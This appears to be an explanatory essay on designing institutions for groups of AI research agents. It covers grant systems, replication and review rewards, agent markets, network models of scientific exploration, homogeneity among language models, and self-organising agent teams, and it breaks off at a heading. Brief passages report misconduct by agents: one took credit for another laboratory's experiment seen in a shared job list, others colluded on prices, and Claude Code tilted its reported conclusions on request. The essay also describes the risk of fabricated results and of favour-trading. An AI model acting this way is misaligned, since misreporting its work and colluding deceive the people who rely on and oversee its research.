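Some investigators are skeptics who propose replications and tests of other laboratories' results. Their proposals compete with everyone else's for computation. They never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check. They receive their grants before they start, so they keep their funding whether or not the result replicates.

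About ten thousand agents have done research in the city, mostly in these project groups. The laboratories have submitted around 150 proposals, of which a few tens have become projects. On a 100-point scale, the judge of boldness scored about 12 points lower on average than the other two judges, whose averages were within a point of each other. If that judge is equally harsh to every proposal, the proposals' ranking doesn't change. Blind spots shared by all three judges would matter more, and Asaria and colleagues call their small panel a minimum.

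The city's first task was to improve pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. The call did not suggest a technique. The laboratories read the literature and proposed "growing" a large model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One laboratory measured a small gain but could not say whether the computation used to train the small model should count against the method. Another found that growing saved computation only if that computation was left out.

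A laboratory not involved in this work then proposed to rebuild the training pipeline and include the small model's training in the total computation. It reported that the grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of the same model trained from scratch. It estimated that growing the model reached that quality with about 30% less computation.

The laboratory trained three models of each kind, and the gap between the two kinds was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the models trained from scratch. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but a peculiarity of the laboratory's set-up could. Its from-scratch results differed considerably from those in the earlier paper because it had rebuilt the training text. Several laboratories that never exchanged messages have tested the claim, and they disagree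 about whether growing a model still beats training from scratch when the compute used to train the small model is counted. The governor has issued another call to resolve the disagreement, and nobody outside the city has reviewed the papers.

Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have done worse, because it would have had to recognize on its own that the accounting question was important, while the city only had to fund a laboratory that had noticed it. But a planner could have read the same early papers, which raised the question openly. The human governor also wrote the later calls in response to those papers, so the agents did not narrow the topic alone.

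Nobody has yet compared Research City with a planner or an unorganised swarm using the same amount of computation. Asaria and colleagues cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than independent agents on the same budget. That result supports having some organisation, but we can't conclude from it whether grants work better than assignments.

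### Rewards for replication and review

Agents can also receive rewards after doing the work. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a shared workspace where agents from different organisations analyse the same data and post their models, settings and scores. When one agent reproduces another's result, both receive a reward. Unlike the priority rule, this gives the original agent a reason to document its work.

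Oyama and colleagues have not reported results from the design. They acknowledge that an agent could collude with the one reproducing its work, or submit many fabricated results. The reward they describe is for successful reproduction, so an agent that finds a mistake will earn less than one that confirms the result unless the designers also reward well-supported refutations.

MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that Törnberg designed and operates, rewards reviewing instead. Agents need credits to publish, and according to Torres they can earn them only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. A submission that needs more evaluation requires more credits. The supply of reviews therefore grows with the number of papers, whereas human journals rely on reviewers' goodwill. Törnberg warns that agents may write shallow reviews to collect credits, trade favours, or find it hard to enter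 the system, and suggests that agents also review the reviews. He has not yet reported whether the rule improves reviewing.

### A market for each step of a task

In the system that Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in *Economy of Minds*, agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. Each has a fixed bid and a rule for when to take part, and the highest eligible bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the task gives for its own step. If W is an agent's wealth, b the winning bid and r the reward, then

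W(current agent) changes by −b + r

W(previous agent) changes by +b

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and the task pays 10 when the verifier completes it. The planner pays 2 to the system, the executor pays 3 to the planner, and the verifier pays 4 to the executor and collects the 10. The planner and executor each make a profit of 1 and the verifier makes 6, although only the verifier collected the reward. If the planner's work were useless, the verifier would rarely be able to finish the task and would eventually run out of money. The planner and executor would then lose their income.

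Agents also pay a regular rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and makes modified copies of the richest. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it can take part, so it gets at least one chance to prove itself. All the agents run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their instructions and bids, so any improvement comes from how the group selects and organises them.

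The results are promising but less clear than they look from the headline figures. On a set of mathematics problems, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, while a single agent without their restrictions scored 51.9%. But the agents averaged only 43.9% across runs, below the single agent. On financial research, they averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for the single agent.

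Qi and colleagues also tested the financial system with parts removed. Average performance fell to 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and 26.0% without corrected replacements for failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing which agents are in the group rather than from the bidding.

In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, John (2026) reports that the team has tested groups of only 10 to 17 agents. The team plans to compare a larger group with a stronger model, and with one model given more time to think, on equal computing budgets. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) offers some evidence on markets and planners from a different system. Using auctions to choose which agent works next was more accurate than instructing a model to choose, at comparable cost.

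These markets depend on a clear reward soon after the work. A benchmark can provide one within minutes, but it may take months to find out whether an early step in a research project was useful. Asaria and colleagues add that bids in language-model markets have favoured speed over quality, which is one reason they rely on reviewers.

### Publishing and funding rules over ten years

Rules that work in a first round of grants may have different effects after several years. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study these effects with SUTO, a simulation in which agents choose topics, submit papers, review one another, apply for grants and leave when their budgets run out. They ran it 61 times, with more than 40,000 simulated researchers in total.

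Agents in SUTO submit real computer science papers that they select from an archive, instead of doing research themselves. The simulation can therefore show how work and money move through a set of institutions, but not which institutions produce more discoveries. Several of its comparisons also use only one run for each set of rules.

Resubmitted papers created far more reviewing work than new researchers did. In the tenth year, each active reviewer wrote about two reviews when researchers could not resubmit rejected papers, whether or not the population was growing. When they could, the figure rose to 6.64 with a stable population but only 5.48 with a growing one, because new researchers also review. Stricter journals added to the load. Reviewers ended up with 5.5 papers a year when acceptance rates fell from 28% to about 20% over the decade, compared with 4.6 when the rate stayed at 30%.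 Researchers submitted most rejected papers to other journals.

Jin and colleagues also doubled the number of papers that researchers could submit from each project, as AI tools might allow. With a fixed number of grants, researchers published 63% more papers, but the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%. The share who never won a grant rose from 37% to 46%. A funder who counted only papers would have seen an improvement and missed both of these changes. When the number of grants increased along with applications, the share still active also fell, from 49% to 29%.

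Exploration was also hard to sustain. The papers furthest from their authors' recent work were accepted 21.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the closest, but once published they received about twice as many citations. Researchers who preferred distant topics ran out of money more often, and 41% remained after ten years, compared with about 53% of the others. Populations made up mostly of explorers started with a wide range of topics but lost much of that range as members left. An institution that wants exploration has to recruit explorers and keep funding them after their early failures.

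### Early winners, floods of proposals and collusion

An early success can bring an agent more funding, which then helps it succeed again. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. To test for it in SUTO, Jin and colleagues compared applicants who had barely won a grant with those who had barely missed one. Over the next three years, the winners received 1.5 units less funding on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 less to 11.5 more, so the test does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

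Funding still became much more unequal over ten years. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36. Luck alone can produce some inequality, because some researchers will win several times even if winning once doesn't help them win again.

Early luck could matter more in a system that copies its richest agents, since a lucky agent's habits would spread before anyone knew whether they were good. Qi and colleagues tested a related worry in their financial market by adding an agent that had access to every tool. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists continued to grow. Research City can hide applicants' reputations from its judges. When the judges can see reputations, the design calls for a lottery among proposals close to the funding line, which reduces the advantage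 of being slightly better known.

Floods of proposals are a more immediate problem, and one small call in Research City drew close to a hundred. An applicant gains from writing a proposal when

qG > w

where q is the chance of winning, G is the value of the grant and w is the cost of writing. For an agent, w is close to zero, so almost any chance is worth taking. An application fee would raise w and discourage weak proposals. It would also discourage unusual ones if reviewers are less likely to accept them, as they were in SUTO.

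MoltJournal's credits require authors to do work in order to submit papers. In one SUTO experiment, papers with at least one rejection went to an average of 3.84 venues. If each submission required three reviews, an author would have to do 11 or 12 for such a paper, which is a good reason to improve it or abandon it. A cap on proposals per laboratory is simpler, but it works only if operators can't get around it by registering more laboratories.

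Research City prevents applicants and judges from exchanging messages to make collusion harder. Letting applicants reply to their reviews might correct some mistakes, but it would also give them a direct way to influence the judges. Banning messages may not be enough, because language models that set prices in simulated markets have kept them above the competitive level with no communication except the prices. In another simulated market that Asaria and colleagues cite, enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference.

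Agents can also take credit for work they did not do. In one funded project, an agent looked through the list of jobs running on the city's computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The city gave the two laboratories separate identities and grants, but their experiments ran on the same machines, where the agent could see both.

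## Keeping different approaches alive

Kitcher's chemists do best when some build models and the rest use X-rays, but a group that starts with such a split may not keep it. If early results favour one method, everyone may switch to it. The abandoned method then produces no further results, so nobody finds out whether the early results were misleading.

Singer and Garzino Demo recount how scientists nearly abandoned the correct explanation for stomach ulcers. The two candidates were excess acid and bacterial infection. After an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, only a few researchers kept working on that explanation. In 1984, Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause.

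### How sharing results can mislead a group

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers who can each work on a well-understood old treatment or test a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

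Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests happen to give disappointing results. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The researchers share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in terms of odds (the chance that the new treatment is better divided by the chance that it is worse). For each disappointing result,

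new odds = old odds × 0.4 / 0.6

The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 / 0.34, or 1.94. Two disappointing results reduce them to 0.86, which is a 46% chance. The other three started out less hopeful, so all four now prefer the old treatment. Working on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never return to it. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

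If the optimist had seen only their own result, their belief would have fallen to 56%. They would have tested the new treatment again, which would have given the group a chance to correct the mistake.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random belief about whether a new method is better than the old one. In each round, they use the method they think is better, then update their belief based on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better. In 10,000 runs for each network, groups arranged in a ring, where each member sees only two others' results, found the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. When the fully connected groups succeeded,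 they took far fewer rounds.

The same trade-off appeared when Zollman tried every possible network of three to six researchers. In a dense network, a run of unlucky results discourages everyone at once. When only one of six researchers was still testing the new method, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round as the most reliable network. A group can wrongly abandon a better method, but if the new method is worse, the group always finds out eventually, because anyone who still believes in it keeps testing it.

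### When fewer links help

The advantage of sparse networks depends on how hard the problem is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that this advantage was not robust to changes in the model's settings. In a 2025 review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman agrees that variety has little value when one option is clearly better, since individuals will probably discover this on their own. In the example of the four researchers, larger trials that misled only 10% of the time would reduce the chance of two misleading results from 16% to 1%.

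However, variety delays agreement, and some ways of preserving it can split a community into camps. Zollman therefore later recommended "transient" diversity, which lasts long enough for a group to test its options and then gives way to agreement. A sparse network can achieve this, and so can giving researchers strong initial opinions.

A 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts seemed to contradict the case for sparse networks. Groups of 16 people searched a map for the point with the highest payoff and did better in networks with shorter paths between members. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, note that those players could reach any point on the map in one move. In technology, by contrast, people often cannot make one discovery until they have made several others.

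Derex and Boyd built this into a game in which 144 students, in groups of six, combined ingredients to treat a virtual virus. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two paths, A and B. To advance past the third ingredient on either path, players had to combine it with the third ingredient from the other.

After each of the 72 trials, players in half of the groups saw what the other five players in their group had made. The other groups spent the first 36 trials in separate pairs. After that, players occasionally visited another pair for three trials. The table shows the share of groups that found each ingredient.

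| | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 trials. Players usually copied a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group followed whichever path produced gains first. Each condition had only 12 groups, but a split of seven successes to none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

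A later simulation, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, found that fully connected networks took 65% longer to combine the two paths than sparse random networks of the same size. An intermediate number of links worked best, and the ideal number depended on population size.

Separated agents can still all choose the same approach. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs took the same path and had nothing to combine. We would expect this result if each pair had tossed a coin to choose its path, since three coins land the same way a quarter of the time. Copies of one AI model may have much stronger shared preferences. If each pair had a 90% chance of taking path A, all three would take the same path 73% of the time. The value of separating agents therefore depends on how differently they behave when apart.

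### How varied agents are

A network can spread good finds only if its members are looking in different places. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave the map task to groups of 16 agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. By default, the agents tended to start at the centre of the map, and the shape of the network made no significant difference to their results. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, the groups' payoffs rose by more than three times the estimated difference between the networks. Shorter paths through the network now helped the agents, as they had helped people.

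Agents proposing research ideas have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8. About 200, or 5%, were not duplicates. The model was an older one, and some repetition is inevitable when every new idea must differ from thousands of others. Instructions also matter. *Nova* (2024) had a model plan literature searches between rounds of ideas, which produced 3.4 times as many unique, novel ideas.

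In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models for repetition by asking each one 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

These figures exaggerate how often models repeat ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all the apparent repetition. The 2024 study of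 research ideas also used a cut-off of 0.8 and may have counted some different ideas as duplicates, although a score of 0.8 can mean different things in different similarity software.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a model to classify 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors involved a river. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers, so we don't know whether people would have been more original.

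*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) classified ideas by the gap they address and the kind of contribution they make, and found that model-generated ideas covered a substantially narrower range than human ones. Each idea may look novel by itself even when most of the collection falls into a few types of project.

Agents seem more varied when someone else has chosen the question. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Across 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. But the number of analyses the agents planned varied less, from 14 to 21 per run,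 compared with 4 to 21 per human team.

The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, but Claude Code's conclusions were easy to manipulate. When told to look for results supporting the hypothesis, it reported support in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. A group that tries many methods therefore needs to decide in advance how it will draw a conclusion from them.

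### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents that start with different approaches may still abandon them when they see what others do. In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported an extreme case from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), a study that had just appeared in Science Advances. The researchers gave each agent one of two meaningless options. Without telling the agents to agree, they repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current choice, and asked it to choose again.

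For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chose the more popular option was close to

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the majority's lead as a share of the group, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group prefers one option, m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. With a β of 3, the next agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority grows until almost everyone agrees.

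For most models, β fell as the group got larger. Agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to the difficulty of spotting a narrow majority in a long list. If this is right, current models may follow majorities in much larger groups, because they read long lists better. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the list's length made little difference when they asked the models only to count.

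De Marzo told Öz that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. Agreeing did no harm because neither option was better, but researchers often have to choose between methods when there is little evidence for either. If an agent can see that 60% of its colleagues have picked one method, it may join them for that reason alone, and the next agent will see a larger majority. Operators could prevent this by hiding the others' choices until each agent has committed to its own.

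### When more sophisticated agents do worse

Variety can also make a group perform worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, every agent predicted demand and decided whether to try to use the resource. If too many tried, it overloaded.

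The "intelligence" in the title refers mostly to the population as a whole. Johnson compared simple, identical agents with populations that mixed different models, learned from past rounds and formed groups. The more sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve more than about 60%.

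The most sophisticated agents usually formed two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. A bloc of three overloads a resource with two places but not one with four. When the resource had one place, this population overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Agents in the simplest population each tried to use the resource with a probability of one in seven, independently of the others, which would overload it about 26% of the time. But this was an unusually strong baseline, because Johnson set that probability using the resource's true capacity, which the other agents did not know.

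The models were also tiny, with at most 410 million parameters. Johnson reports that when Mori and colleagues repeated the game with GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, these models did worse than the small ones. Research agents could face the same problem if they had to compete for a few processors or laboratory instruments without a queue. The game shows that a mixture of models can behave like two or three large blocs instead of many independent individuals, but it doesn't test whether varied agents discover more.

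### Whether prompts, memories and model families create independence

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that groups of different agents should make deeper breakthroughs than any single model. They rely partly on Hong and Page's result that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals on a hard problem. This can happen because problem-solvers with different methods get stuck in different places, so one can often continue where another has stopped. The argument doesn't apply if the agents all get stuck in the same place.

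They suggest three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is to increase the randomness with which a model chooses its words. This seems to achieve little by itself, since Jiang and colleagues found high similarities even with the randomness set fairly high.

The second is to give agents different prompts or roles, such as asking one to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Similarly, *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still tended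 to propose digital and technological solutions.

Roles can change how agents work without changing what they conclude. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave their coding agents an anti-immigration viewpoint, the agents chose different methods but reached much the same estimates and verdicts. That is reassuring if one wants unbiased analysis, but it also suggests that giving an agent a role doesn't make it think independently. Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that a model can check its own work just by playing devil's advocate, because the critic has the same knowledge gaps as the author.

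Giving agents different things to read or remember may work better than giving them different roles. The literature searches in *Nova* brought in new information, whereas a role only affects how an agent uses what it already knows. Human specialists differ largely because they have read different papers and done different experiments. An operator could imitate this by giving each laboratory its own archive and letting it build its own notes before it sees anyone else's.

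The last suggestion is to use models with different training data or designs. Models from different companies do sometimes work differently. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each in 70%. But the similar answers across models in *Artificial Hivemind* and the correlated errors that Kohli measured suggest that switching companies provides much less independence than one might hope. These comparisons cover only language models, so they do not test Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal to also combine language models with systems that reason in other ways, such as by formal logic.

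An operator can therefore do a lot to make agents start in different places and use different methods, but getting them to think of different questions is harder. For now, the most dependable way is probably for someone to assign the less popular questions, as OpenAI's staff did with the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Effects on human research

If many scientists take advice from the same few models, human research could lose variety too. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a warning from Messeri and Crockett (2024) that science could become a "monoculture", in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI while believing they are still exploring everything. The warning is about what could happen and is not based on a measurement of how far topics have narrowed.

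A small test shows how research approaches could begin to converge. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) had a Claude Haiku model suggest one research direction to each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. The model tailored its suggestions to each person, but some researchers still received the same ideas. They could not have noticed this from their own suggestions, which may have been new to them and well suited to their work.

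## How a group of agents becomes organised: by design or on its own

Either people or agents have to make the rules for checking results, sharing computation and keeping different approaches going. People wrote them for Research City, the system that Asaria and colleagues designed, while agents in the 936-agent study founded their own journal. In human science, such rules developed slowly, and nobody planned the whole system.

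### Why human institutions took centuries

The Royal Society in London launched the first scientific journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, in 1665. According to the Royal Society's *Transparency and equity have become central values in modern academic publishing* (2023), the editor alone decided what to print for almost a hundred years, and formal peer review took nearly two hundred years to develop. Referees have written reports for the Society since 1832. Most journals did not routinely use outside expert reviewers until the twentieth century.

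*The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2018) traces refereeing mainly to the needs of gentlemanly societies, rather than to catching mistakes. These societies wanted to share responsibility for editorial decisions, protect their finances and control who received prestige. Printing was expensive, so a society had to be selective, and members had to trust the people who chose on their behalf. Law also played a part, because early forms of review developed alongside state licensing and censorship of books.

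In *What was the function of early peer review?* (2018), Moxham and Fyfe explain that getting a paper through the Society's complicated procedures later became a mark of prestige, and that by the early twentieth century such publications counted heavily in British academic careers. They also note that nobody used the term "peer review" until the early 1970s.

Agents don't have to pay for printing or wait for a profession to change how it promotes people. But people still need a reason to trust what a group of agents publishes, and a new institution has no track record.

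### Two million agents that rarely answer each other

Agents can organise themselves quickly. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone developed roles and shared conventions within days, in pursuit of goals nobody had set. But a large population doesn't always organise itself.

Moltbook is a social network of more than two million AI agents, none of which has to reply to another. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agents could do things together that they could not do alone. The researchers' own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted problems with known answers and left the other members to discuss them.

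The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. Li and colleagues also posted school arithmetic problems and had several of their agents supply the necessary facts in separate comments, so a reader had to combine them. In the simplest task, an agent had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Results where agents replied |
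|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the sequence correctly |

Across the hard questions, Moltbook's agents reached the right answer 0.14% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many of these agents ran on, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they answered alone. Nearly all of this gap comes from unanswered posts. On the 35 questions that got comments, the discussions were right three times and the two models alone were right five and seven times, a difference too small to show that discussion did harm.

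The right answer appeared in the comments on four of the 35 questions, so the discussions as a whole did no better than their individual members. A language model rated 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant, and many simply praised the question. Li and colleagues removed these comments and any that stated an answer, then gave the rest to nine models as hints. Some models improved and others got worse.

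The arithmetic problems suggest that the agents could work together but seldom did. Twelve comments attempted a solution, and 11 were correct. Li and colleagues also examined ordinary posts on the network and found that even popular ones drew single replies and hardly any conversation. Moltbook's members have no shared task and no reward for answering well, so the test is good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce organisation, but we can't infer much from it about agents that have a shared goal.

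### Teams that form and re-form

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a group of agents that does have a shared goal, to raise the score of a machine learning program. The group usually has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six run experiments, and three analysts study past results and propose new experiments.

The group starts without teams. Its members suggest research directions on a shared forum, criticise one another's suggestions, and vote on whether to continue the discussion. Once a majority wants to stop, the analyst whose name comes last alphabetically writes down who will work on what. Each team then runs its own experiments, but everyone can see all the results, including a list of failures. If a team's last ten or so experiments have brought no improvement, an analyst can reopen the discussion, and the agents may merge, split or close teams.

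All the teams build on the best program found so far, so a change that looked better only by luck would mislead everyone. To prevent this, the agents compare each improvement, Δ, with σ, which measures how much the score varies when the same program runs with different random numbers:

- if Δ is more than 2σ, the group adopts the change
- if Δ is between 0 and 2σ, an agent repeats the run, and the group adopts the change only if both runs beat the current best
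- if Δ is zero or less, the group rejects the change

Gao and colleagues compared the group with Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent runs one experiment after another. Both used the same model and the same amount of computation for experiments. On 24 biomedical tasks, the group's programs ranked on average at the 74th percentile of human entries and the single agent's at the 66th. Another task was to predict how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein. Over three runs, the group's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent's. Without further changes, the group's best method for this task raised the average correlation across 217 sets of protein data from 0.657, the previous best, to 0.700.

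The results on training a small language model are more mixed. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The group reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. But in longer runs the single agent finished at 0.9773 and the group at 0.9777, a difference smaller than the random variation between runs. When both started from the group's best program, the group found seven further improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was a change the single agent had never proposed.

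The group also used more tokens, because only the computation for experiments was held equal, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of organisation from the benefit of more thinking. The extra tokens matter less when experiments are expensive, as they often are in science.

### Removing one mechanism at a time

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Gao and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table shows scores on four tasks: predicting which drugs block a channel that controls heart rhythm, working out which cells communicate, predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma, and training the language model. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

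| Version | Heart channel | Cell communication | Plasma binding | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| No comments on each other's work | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Teams fixed in advance | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| Agents working separately | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

Removing any of the mechanisms made the result worse on every task, and the most harmful removal varied by task. Gao and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms deal with different problems. For example, comments help when each agent sees only part of the evidence, and a shared record keeps agents from repeating one another's work.

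However, each figure comes from a single run. When Gao and colleagues ran the full system three times on the heart task, it scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862. The average, 0.853, is the same as the score of the agents working separately. The full system's language model result in the table is also the best of three runs. The biggest drops, such as the one from 0.924 to 0.435, are less likely to be due to chance, but nobody has repeated those runs.

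The evidence that agents benefit from reorganising during a run is especially weak. Gao and colleagues copied the teams and hypotheses that agents had chosen at the start of a successful run, then prevented any later changes. This version scored 0.9794 on the language model task, where lower scores are better. That is worse than 0.9777, but slightly better than one of the full system's runs, which scored 0.9795. The evidence for letting agents choose their first teams is stronger. Agents that chose their teams and then kept them scored 0.9806, compared with 0.9833 for teams fixed in advance.

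A group of two, with one analyst and one experimenter, also reached 0.9777, although a group that small has little room to reorganise. On a version of the spike protein task in which agents started from scratch, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and fourteen scored 0.506. Groups of nine did best only on the heart task. Gao and colleagues suggest running a small trial for each new task and choosing the smallest group beyond which results stop improving.

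### Fixed order, free roles

The agents in AutoScientists chose their teams, but people designed the forum, the two roles, the vote and the rule for accepting changes. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested more directly how much to leave to the agents. In one experiment, groups of eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini worked on complicated business tasks, such as settling a dispute over resources between a company's executives. A language model rated their answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

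- when a coordinator gave every agent a role, the average score was 0.640
- when agents worked in a fixed order, saw the finished work of those before them and chose their own roles, it was 0.724
- when agents announced the roles they wanted and then made a final choice, it was 0.510
- when all the agents chose at once, knowing only which roles they had taken in earlier tasks, it was 0.503

Agents that chose at the same time often picked the same role. The fixed order also beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% with three stronger models in groups of 16. Dochkina attributes this to combining minimal structure with free choice. But agents working in order could also read what others had already finished, so a coordinator that waited for each result before assigning the next role might have done just as well. Working in order is also slow, since the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

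The value of assigned roles may depend on the model. In another of Dochkina's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when agents chose their own roles, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, did 9.6% worse. If this pattern holds across other models, agents will need less detailed direction as models improve, but two models are not enough to establish it.

### Seven principles for designed institutions

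Törnberg argues that people should design institutions for agents deliberately, starting from what social scientists know about human ones. He draws particularly on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, and on philosophers who study how groups acquire knowledge. He proposes seven principles:

- **Reciprocal contributions.** Agents that benefit from a shared resource also have to contribute to it, for instance by reviewing papers in order to publish their own.
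- **Accountable authority.** Reviewers and editors earn their powers through good decisions, record their reasons, and face independent appeals.
- **Separate functions.** A journal judges whether a claim is sound separately from how much attention it deserves. It can then publish every sound result, including replications and negative findings, and use importance only to rank them.
- **Independent perspectives.** Research covers competing approaches. Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and they submit their judgments before seeing anyone else's.
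- **Criticism and correction.** Publication is provisional. Agents earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges, and a correction is linked to later work that relied on the disputed finding.
- **Human direction.** People decide on the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents decide how to pursue the goals.
- **Learning and adaptation.** People test the rules, watch for informal habits that get around them, and revise them.

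These principles can conflict. Törnberg warns that promoting reviewers on their past performance may encourage conformity and concentrate power among those already established. A public record of what agents do makes them easier to hold accountable, but may also help them coordinate without permission.

Some of the principles have more support than others. Kohli measured correlated errors, which are a good reason to seek independent perspectives, but no one has tested reciprocal contributions among agents. Törnberg has built five of the principles into MoltJournal, whose rules agents can read directly, but has not yet reported results. He presents all seven as proposals to test, because agents may not respond to rules as people do.

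### A plain instruction that worked better

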